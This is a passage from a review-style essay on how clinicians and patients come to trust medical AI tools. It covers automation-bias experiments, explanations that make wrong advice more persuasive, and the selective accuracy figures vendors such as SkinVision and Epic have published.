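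Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed five psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark as they used an AI tool on four invented patients. The psychologists had no test results for the tool. It used patients' questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, and showed its level of certainty and which answers counted for and against each suggestion.

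The psychologists' trust grew as they used the tool, mainly because its suggestions matched their own judgements. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it". Agreement is a poor test of the tool's quality, because the developers had trained the model to imitate treatment choices that the clinic's psychologists had made for earlier patients. If the psychologists tended to make a particular mistake, the model would probably repeat it, and they would trust it more because it agreed with them. Anyone who knew where the training labels came from could see this problem.

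The explanations did help in one case, because they drew attention to a fact that the psychologists could verify. Several psychologists had overlooked that a patient with low questionnaire scores had answered "yes" to having a phobia. They noticed the answer when they saw it in the explanation, and could then check it against the patient's record.

Even so, the psychologists trusted the tool only to send clear cases on to an interview, not to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. They also worried that it ignored what patients had written in their own words, which might reveal a risk of suicide. One said, "I don't know how reliable or valid the model is". Its developers had tested it on patients held back from training and found an average success rate of 79% across the four treatments, but did not show the psychologists these results. Kelly and colleagues conclude that wider use would depend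 on evidence of this kind. The group was small and already optimistic about AI, and Kelly had helped to develop the model.

### A part in development

Clinicians who help build a tool learn more about its design than a tutorial could teach them. A radiologist who helped set the threshold for a nodule detection tool, for example, would know why it raises so many false alarms. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, cite research suggesting that involving users can increase their trust and help them calibrate it.

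Their own review found that developers rarely involve clinicians throughout development. It covers 45 articles, 24 of them by teams that had designed a working tool and shown it to clinicians. Only five of the 24 teams consulted clinicians at three or more points, and 12 reported asking for their views only after the tool was finished. Seven made trust a main measure. Some teams may have consulted clinicians without reporting it, so clinicians may have been involved more than these figures suggest.

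Taking part can also improve the tool. While preparing the slides for the prostate cancer tool, Cai and colleagues learned that pathologists wanted to know how it handled difficult cases, such as crushed tissue. The team could not answer, because the training labels covered only the grade of cancer. The team first put off labelling difficult types of case as too expensive, but did so when the model stopped improving. The new labels helped the team improve the model and tell pathologists where it was weak. The team also retrained the model on cases that pathologists find hard.

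AICare, a Chinese system that estimates patients' risks from their health records, changed in a similar way. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes six years of development with senior kidney specialists and obstetricians. The doctors rejected models that gave a single risk score, because the score did not show how the disease had progressed. The developers switched to a model that charts a patient's risk from visit to visit and shows which measurements affected it.

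The AICare team then asked 16 clinicians to assess patients with and without the system. With it, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. More confidence without more accuracy is not clearly an improvement, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a small gain in accuracy. Senior clinicians spent more time questioning the system's reasoning, while junior ones used it to organise their own. Clinicians who disagreed with the system did not necessarily trust it less, provided that it could show plausible evidence.

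None of these three publications compares the trust of clinicians who helped to develop a tool with that of similar clinicians who did not. The Google team describes its own project, and the AICare study compares the same clinicians with and without the system. Taking part in development may build trust, but these publications offer no controlled evidence that it does.

Comparing clinicians who helped develop an AI tool with those who didn't would be misleading, because clinicians who volunteer for such work probably like AI more to begin with. They may also be too forgiving of a tool they helped to make. A better study would recruit more volunteers than the project needs, choose the participants at random, and later give all the volunteers the same finished tool with some wrong advice mixed in. If participants accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice than the other volunteers,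 taking part would have improved their judgement as well as their opinion of the tool.

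## Whether people who know how AI works catch its mistakes

Knowing how developers built a tool might make clinicians more comfortable with it without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision software. Many researchers propose education as a remedy, hoping that people who know how AI goes wrong will check its advice more carefully.

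The bias can be large even among specialists. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) next to suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

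### Doctors with AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course was on large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and write fluent answers. It covered what these models can do, how to write requests to them and how to judge their output.

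Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the diagnoses, the evidence the doctor gave for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the errors. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

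Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect these doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

The 14 points are also hard to interpret because the comparison group had good advice in all six cases. A doctor who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, and would probably have scored lower than a doctor with good advice. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much that help can raise scores. In that trial, 58 trained doctors averaged 71.4% per case when they could consult a language model and 42.6% with only their usual resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

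If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, almost exactly the gain from the help in the earlier trial. The doctors may therefore have done about as well as they would have without ChatGPT, which would be a smaller problem than doing worse. The comparison is rough because doctors with sound advice scored 13.5 points higher in the later trial than doctors with a language model did in the earlier one, so the cases or the advice must have differed. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than having none.

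Doctors in the earlier trial also made the opposite error. The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it, so the doctors had either not asked for its answers or overruled good ones.

A more important limit for judging design information is that the researchers chose which errors to include, so the errors didn't follow ChatGPT's own pattern of failure. Knowing exactly which diseases ChatGPT tends to miss, or having read a model card, would therefore have helped a doctor little. The trial tested whether doctors check individual answers carefully, and it provides little evidence on whether knowing a tool's real weaknesses helps people predict its errors.

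A shorter course for students had a similar result. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, so more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed did worse after consulting the chatbot.

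Afterwards the students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who became more accurate and those who became less accurate gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. The students seem to have known the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Again, there was no comparison group that skipped the lecture.

A proper test would assign doctors to training at random, give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and count how often each group followed each kind. The advice should include the tool's own mistakes as well as planted ones. Neither Lahore trial nor the student exercise did this, so they leave the value of AI literacy training largely untested.

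### Explanations that support wrong answers

Clinicians can also look for mistakes in the reasons an AI gives for an answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). Some cases came with an AI model's predictions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, shown as heat maps on the X-rays, and 231 did not.

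Some of the predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a biased one that consistently misjudged certain patients. Healthcare Dive reports that the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided level, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the drop was 2.3 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

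Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that this might have kept them from rejecting the biased predictions, since someone who doesn't expect bias may not look for it in a heat map. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by teaching participants about bias and seeing whether they did better.

Information about the model's design might have helped where the heat maps did not, if it had described the model's bias. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had often missed heart disease in women. A clinician who knew this could be more wary of a low risk estimate for a woman than for a man, and so better distinguish right advice from wrong. A heat map could not help the clinician do this. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this kind of information about design.

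Written reasons can be more persuasive than a heat map. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, whom the paper often calls physicians. In each of 15 exam-style cases, the students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, saw advice from GPT-4o (a model behind ChatGPT), and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the AI's reasons. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on an earlier set of questions from the same test bank.

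Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the net gain was about 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It gives the net gain as 3.2 points, but its other figures imply about 1.9. The effects go in the same direction in both drafts, but their exact size is uncertain.

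The researchers also inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was from how far they moved their points. When advice that came with an explanation was right, students moved as though the AI were right 88.2% of the time, 15.2 points above its true accuracy. When explained advice was wrong, they moved as though the AI were right 79.2% of the time, 6.2 points too high. The 15.2-point overestimate therefore applies only when the advice was right. Explanations probably did not cause most of that overestimate, since the paper reports that they raised this measure by only 4.3 points.

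Khanna and colleagues think the problem is that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. An unsure human colleague often hesitates or hedges, which can alert listeners, but GPT-4o's explanations gave the students no such clue. Students who saw the explanations were also 4.6 points more confident in their answers, on a 100-point scale, when the AI was wrong.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern among 623 members of the public. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about 2 of them. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images or written reasons from a language model. Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

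In these three studies, some participants saw the AI's advice alone and others saw it with an explanation. The differences between them, in percentage points of accuracy, show what the explanation added:

| Explanation | Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Jabbour and colleagues) | Hospital clinicians | +1.5 (ordinary model) | +2.3 (biased model) |
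| Heat maps (Xu and colleagues) | Public | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Similar images (Xu and colleagues) | Public | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Written reasons (Xu and colleagues) | Public | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Written reasons (Khanna and colleagues) | Medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, but among the public, the kinds of explanation that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written reasons also helped the students when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Both groups behaved like the more accepting clinician in the two-tool example, who takes more right advice and more wrong advice.

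Citations can have the same effect on doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the answer.

When the physicians thought that a source supported the model's answer, they accepted 77% of its right corrections but also 65% of its wrong contradictions. When they thought that no source did, they accepted 34% and 8%. They were therefore worse at telling right advice from wrong when they saw support, with a gap of 12 points between the two rates instead of 26. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians judged for themselves whether a source gave support and may have been readier to see it for answers they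 already found plausible.

All of these explanations concern single outputs. A language model can produce reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. Information about design, such as a model card, is the same for every patient, so it can't make a particular wrong answer sound convincing. It can help a doctor see that the answer is wrong only if it names a group of patients for whom the tool does badly and the doctor recognises that this patient belongs to it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that design information harms judgement, but better evidence against the idea that people will pick out an AI's errors once they can see its reasons.

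### Medical knowledge and knowledge of AI

Doctors in the skin study seemed much harder to mislead than the public. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the more difficult task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It also quotes Xu, who thinks an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

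The doctors' resilience to the AI's errors is less impressive than it looks, because their accuracy had almost no room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice can't lower a doctor's accuracy on a case they would have got wrong anyway. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, yet with its help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 33% of the time, and the right answer was among their three choices about 60% of the time. They often didn't use correct advice, so some of their apparent resistance to errors may be a general reluctance to follow the AI.

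Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the doctors to defer to the AI. The researchers classed people as deferential if they gave right answers only in cases where the AI was right. But each person saw only two or three cases with wrong advice, so someone who ignored the AI and found those cases too hard would also have counted as deferential. This made weak diagnosticians more likely to get the label, which may partly explain why deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

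Other studies support the idea that clinical experience partly protects people. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were still right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* covers 20 trainee radiologists who judged written breast cancer cases. Those further along in training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller.

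Skill may protect people less against an AI's mistakes when they lack confidence. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, able students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 points when it was wrong. Weak students who were overconfident gained the most. An explanation that corrects a weak student's mistake can lead a good but hesitant student to abandon the right answer.

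A doctor who has learned that ChatGPT makes confident mistakes may be suspicious of a diagnosis but lack the medical knowledge to tell whether it is wrong. This could explain why trained doctors in Lahore did worse with flawed advice, although the trial did not test this explanation. AI literacy training may therefore help most in a doctor's own specialty, where a suspicious doctor knows what to look for.

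### Warnings about individual cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the Lahore team's second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six invented patients. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues, and scored 7.6 points higher on the same kind of reasoning test. The margin of error ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

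One cue was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging the results from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating appeared as a traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. Green recommendations still carried the standard warnings.

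Every doctor in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably had more effect, because the benchmark figure is the same for all six patients and can't show which three recommendations are wrong. Half of the recommendations contained errors, so a high benchmark figure would have made the advice seem more reliable than it was, and on its own might have encouraged overreliance. Its main use in this trial may have been to set the point at which the light turned red.

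The light may also work less well in practice than it did here. The researchers created the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, and three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with an altered answer. Models that learn from similar text may share some of ChatGPT's own mistakes, so they could agree with a wrong answer and turn the light green. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would test this.

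A probability for each case is not enough to help people catch the AI's mistakes if it comes from the same system as the advice. Khanna and colleagues showed some students a single recommendation and others the AI's two best options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding explanations lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers think the probabilities left students uncertain and the explanations then gave them false certainty. They propose showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident. From a model of their data, they estimate that this would achieve 70% of the best possible result, compared with 52% if everyone always saw explanations, but they have not tested the rule on doctors or students in their experiment.

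*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits a language model's answer into single factual claims and checks each one against medical guidelines. A doctor could then see, for example, that the diagnosis and the drug agree with the guideline but the dose does not, and would know to look up the dose. A list of confirmed facts might also make people trust the whole answer too readily, so to show that the method improves judgement, researchers would have to compare how many wrong claims doctors accept with and without the checks.

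When doctors see the AI's advice may also affect whether they defer to it. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the advice and showed it to others at the start. Among doctors who saw written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers suggest software should make users commit to a diagnosis before showing them an alternative.

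The evidence for having doctors commit to an answer before they see the tool's is mixed. By the end of the task, accuracy was about the same in either order. Committing first can also do harm by making doctors cling to their mistakes, as many did in the simulations that Cabitza and colleagues pooled. It may be a good rule only where the doctor is usually better than the tool.

The approaches that seem to have helped gave clinicians a reason to treat some of the AI's answers differently from others, which general courses and fluent explanations did not. The traffic light showed the Lahore doctors which recommendations to examine, and the Google team's slides showed pathologists when the model was more reliable than they were. Even the explanations in the Danish psychologists' tool were useful when they pointed to an answer that the psychologists had overlooked and could look up.

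Information about a tool's design can help clinicians catch its mistakes if developers say which cases it gets wrong and how to recognise them. The Dutch radiologists' tutorial came close to doing this, but the study used only cancer patients' scans, so it could hardly show whether the radiologists would use what they had learned to dismiss a false alarm. In a better test, researchers would tell radiologists which types of nodule cause most of the tool's false alarms, then give them ordinary hospital scans on which some of the flags are wrong.

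## Whether design information makes people accept poor tools

Clinicians in these experiments worked with whatever AI the researchers gave them. In practice, somebody has to choose the tool, and the makers of a poor tool can describe its design as easily as the makers of a good one. A description helps people choose a good tool only if it would not also fit a poor one.

### An advertisement for a skin cancer app

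Cadario and colleagues tested their argument outside the laboratory with Google search advertisements for SkinVision, a Dutch smartphone app that rates photographs of moles and other skin spots for cancer risk. In one version they wrote that the algorithm "checks if skin moles are cancerous moles", and in the other that it "checks how similar skin moles are in shape/size/color to cancerous moles".

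Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time and on the version with the explanation 6.36% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that a feeling of understanding can increase the use of medical AI in real life. However, the figures do not show how many people installed the app or acted on its ratings. Google's software also decides who sees which advertisement, so the two audiences may have differed.

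The extra words nearly doubled the click rate but didn't mention how often the app is right. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), a BMJ review of nine studies, was the best evidence on accuracy at the time. Its summary lists SkinVision's sensitivity as 80% and its specificity as 78% for cancers and precancers. Both figures come from one set of 108 skin lesions, 35 of them cancers or precancers, and apply only when the app also used patients' answers to a questionnaire. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 63% and 92%. A revised version of the app had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79% on another set of lesions, but that test covered only melanoma. Freeman and colleagues concluded that people cannot rely on these apps to detect every skin cancer.

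Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one mole and 10 of the moles are cancers, an assumed rate of 1%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the app flags 8 of the 10 cancers and wrongly rates the other 2 as low-risk. With a specificity of 78%, it also flags about 218 of the 990 harmless moles, so only about 1 in 28 people with a high-risk rating has cancer. A low-risk rating is right for 772 of 774 people, or 99.7%, but telling all 1,000 users that their mole was harmless would be right 99% of the time.

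Experience with the app fits this arithmetic fairly well. In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults, and Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, followed 18,960 people who used it. The algorithm rated 23.5% of their checks as high risk, close to the 22.6% predicted in the example. Users made an average of more than three checks each, so 37% of them had at least one high-risk rating. Dermatologists working for the service then reviewed the photographs and downgraded about a third of the high-risk ones, so the whole service raises fewer false alarms than the algorithm alone.

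The two people with a missed cancer are harmed if the rating keeps them from seeing a doctor. According to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, Dutch researchers asked 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a skin lesion whether they would still go after a low-risk rating. Half said they would stay home. The researchers are now studying what people actually do.

### One phrase for every version

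SkinVision's accuracy has varied a great deal between versions and between tests. Freeman and colleagues give three results for the same 108 lesions, depending on the app's version and whether it used the questionnaire. Two later evaluations used other patients. *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (2022) covers 785 lesions. SkinVision funded the study but took no part in its design or analysis. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), Jahn, Navarini and colleagues assessed 1,204 lesions from patients in Basel who had had melanoma or were at high risk of it. They checked the app against laboratory diagnosis where available, and otherwise against the combined judgement of dermatologists and two other imaging systems.

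The last two columns apply each result to the same 1,000 users, 10 of them with cancer.

| Test of SkinVision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found, of 10 | False alarms, among 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, 108 lesions | 26% | 75% | 2.6 | 248 |
| Revised version, same lesions | 71% | 56% | 7.1 | 436 |
| Revised version with questionnaire, same lesions | 80% | 78% | 8.0 | 218 |
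| *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* | 86.9% | 70.4% | 8.7 | 293 |
| Jahn and colleagues, laboratory diagnosis | 83.3% | 60.0% | 8.3 | 396 |
| Jahn and colleagues, combined judgement | 41.3% | 82.9% | 4.1 | 169 |

These results do not rank the versions exactly, because the Basel team looked only for melanoma, while the others also counted precancers and other skin cancers. The Basel laboratory result also rests on only six melanomas. But the phrase about shape, size and colour would have described the app equally well in every row of the table. Someone who clicked on it might have got an app that finds 3 in 10 cancers or one that finds nearly 9 in 10.

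Two weeks after publishing the review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, the BMJ corrected it. The reviewers had mistaken SkinScan, an app that did badly in a 2014 test on 15 lesions, for the skinScan app that a company named TeleSkin was then selling. The tested app was an early form of SkinVision. The reviewers had found no peer-reviewed study of TeleSkin's app, which carried the same European safety mark as SkinVision. If ten specialists could confuse two products with almost the same name, a person searching an app store has little chance of matching each app to its evidence.

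### What the seller chooses to show

Sellers who do publish test results still choose which ones. SkinVision has advertised a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78% from a study of stored images. Freeman and colleagues explain why the 95% is probably too high. Of the study's 285 cancers and precancers, 90 were melanomas from the app's own users, who had uploaded a laboratory diagnosis after the app rated the mole as medium or high risk. This group could not include melanomas that the app had rated as low risk. The other 195 came from earlier studies in which experts had taken the photographs.

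SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* cites the 785-lesion study and reports a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 80.1%. The study's overall specificity was 70.4%. The 80.1% covers only the 367 lesions included as harmless comparisons, and the specificity was 45.5% on lesions that had aroused suspicion. Among the 990 harmless moles, a specificity of 80.1% would produce about 197 false alarms, compared with 293 at 70.4% and 540 at 45.5%. SkinVision could argue that most of its users' moles resemble the comparison lesions, but doctors cannot weigh that argument because the company does not tell them which lesions the 80.1% covers.

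The company also reports that app users had 32% more insurance claims for cancers and precancers than similar people without the app. That matches the finding by Smak Gregoor and colleagues that 6.0% of users had such a claim, against 4.6% of non-users. The company leaves out the same paper's finding that claims for harmless moles and growths were more than three times as common among users (5.9%, against 1.7%). Users were probably more worried about their skin to begin with, since even those who received only low-risk ratings had about twice the odds of a claim for a harmless lesion.

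A randomised trial removes most of that problem. MDedge reports that Dutch researchers gave about half of just over 19,000 volunteers free access to SkinVision for a year. The rate of skin cancer was 2.66% with the app and 2.27% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Melanoma was no more common with the app. Visits for harmless lesions rose from 2.6% to 3.9%. The volunteers knew the purpose of the trial, so those without the app may have taken more care to see a doctor. Few cancers were found in the year. SkinVision helped fund the trial, and the result was unfavourable to the company.

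After a hospital in Ghent tested the SkinVision app on patients at its skin clinic, the company published *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent*. The company called the app's 83% sensitivity a solid result and noted that the difficult cases at such a clinic can affect specificity, but it gave no figure for specificity. Some of its objections are reasonable, such as that the data were from 2021 to 2023 and that the researchers had photographed hairy skin, for which the company says the app is unsuitable. But sensitivity alone cannot show that an app is any good, because an app that rated every mole as high risk would have a sensitivity of 100%.

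None of these figures is false, and SkinVision publishes more evidence than most of its competitors. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* reports that a task force of European dermatologists found 420 skin apps, paid and free. Only 20% of them linked to evidence in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and the article counts five randomised trials among that evidence. Researchers have found SkinVision's weak points largely because they have tested it so often.

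### Why readers miss what is absent

A person who reads that an app checks a mole's shape, size and colour can picture a sensible procedure, much like a dermatologist's. A doctor who knows how to examine a mole has usually had years of training, so it is fairly safe to infer good results from the method. That inference isn't safe for software, because anyone can write the same description of any program, including one that works badly. The reader then relies on a feeling of understanding instead of evidence. If that feeling raises acceptance of every tool equally, it does harm wherever the tool is worse than the judgement it replaces, as tool B was in the two-tool example.

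Test results would correct this, but only for readers who notice when they are missing. To notice that an external validation is missing, a reader has to know that such tests exist and that internal tests overstate a model's performance. In the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changing the label from internal to external validation raised patients' chance of trusting the device by less than 3 percentage points. People who respond so little to an external validation when they see one are unlikely to look for it when it is missing.

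Even complete information can be hard to interpret. SkinVision tells doctors that it trained its model on more than 200,000 images "from diverse demographics". Further down, in a list of upcoming studies, it says it plans to collect data on darker skin from 2025 to 2027. A dermatologist who reads both statements closely might ask how many dark-skinned patients are in the training data now. A patient with dark skin has the most reason to ask, but would probably never see either statement.

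A poorly chosen prediction target is even harder to spot, because the description can be accurate and sound reasonable. One example is the hospital software that used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Hundreds of American hospitals were using another model with a doubtful target before outsiders published a test of it.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic patient record software, supplied hospitals with a model that scans those records and warns staff of patients at risk. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5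 expected from guessing. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

Epic had reported much better figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives the company's range as 0.76 to 0.83, from studies at three sites, and the average of three outside studies as 0.65. Epic disputed the Michigan results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. He called that definition "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful".

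A billing code records what a hospital charged for. A patient can have sepsis without the code, and the code does not show when the illness began, which is what a warning system needs to predict. So a label with Epic's own figures could have been accurate and still misled a doctor who took "sepsis" to mean the illness. A line saying that the model predicted billing codes might have alerted that doctor, just as "predicts cost" might have alerted someone to the problem with the other software.

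Epic's figures could not have helped a hospital compare the company's products either. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for its model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, and outside studies averaged 0.70. The sepsis model ranked patients better than this readmission model on Epic's figures, but worse on the outside figures. The tasks differ, and several of the readmission studies had weaknesses, but a reader of Epic's figures could not tell which of them outside studies would support.

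One external validation is not always enough to judge a tool. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. A seller could truthfully report only the 0.83 as external validation.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as learning from each hospital's own patients and using an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The model's positive predictive value was still low, so most of its alerts were probably false, and its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. The new definition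 addresses the Michigan criticism, though these publications do not show that the criticism prompted the change.

The sepsis case is good evidence that scrutinizing a design can reveal a weak tool and perhaps lead to a stronger one. It is weaker evidence for showing the design to users, because researchers with thousands of patient records found the fault, after hundreds of hospitals had already accepted the model. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them locally first.

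### Experiments on the quality of the data

Researchers have occasionally varied how good a system's training data appear to be. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is This AI Trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a prototype of a non-medical classification system. They varied the quality of the labels on its training data and whether its results showed racial bias. Good labels made the data seem more credible, and people who found the data credible trusted the system more. That effect disappeared when people saw that the system's results were biased.

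So a good description of the data can lead people to trust a tool until they see its bad results. This is reassuring where users can see those results, but someone using a skin cancer app usually cannot, since they may learn of a missed cancer only months later. The order of the evidence matters because people get the seller's description before they decide to use a tool and see its errors afterwards, if at all.

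In health care, even an honest description may not warn people in time. In the survey by Bracic and colleagues, telling patients that the training data were skewed did not deter them.

### Which disclosures separate good tools from poor ones

A useful check on any disclosure is whether the maker of a poor tool could truthfully publish the same thing.

| Disclosure | Could a poor tool have it too? | What the reader must know |
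|---|---|---|
| A sentence or diagram on the method | Yes | Nothing helps, because it does not vary with quality |
| The number of training images | Yes | Whom the images show, and who labelled them |
| Sensitivity alone | Yes, by flagging nearly everything | The specificity from the same test |
| The developer's own sensitivity and specificity, or AUC | Often | How the testers chose the cases |
| The exact prediction target | Yes, but an informed reader may see the problem | How the target differs from the illness |
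| Outside tests on similar patients, including the unfavourable ones | Much less easily | Whether the tests cover the current version |
| A randomised trial against usual care | Much less easily | Which outcomes the trial measured |

The lower rows are more informative because the seller has less control over them. Results would also be easier to use if sellers stated them as counts at a realistic rate of disease. "About 218 false alarms for every 8 cancers found" is more useful to a patient than a specificity of 78%, and a hospital can compare it directly with another tool's figure.

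No one knows whether people would choose better with this information. Bracic and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues described invented tools, so patients had no real quality to detect. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a sound model and a biased one but did not tell them how either was built, and the Dutch radiologists' tutorial covered only one tool. No published experiment appears to have given people true descriptions of a good clinical tool and a poor one, then measured both how often they chose the good one and how much wrong advice they accepted from each. No one seems to have rerun the SkinVision advertisement with the app's false-alarm rate in place of the phrase about shape, size and colour, either.

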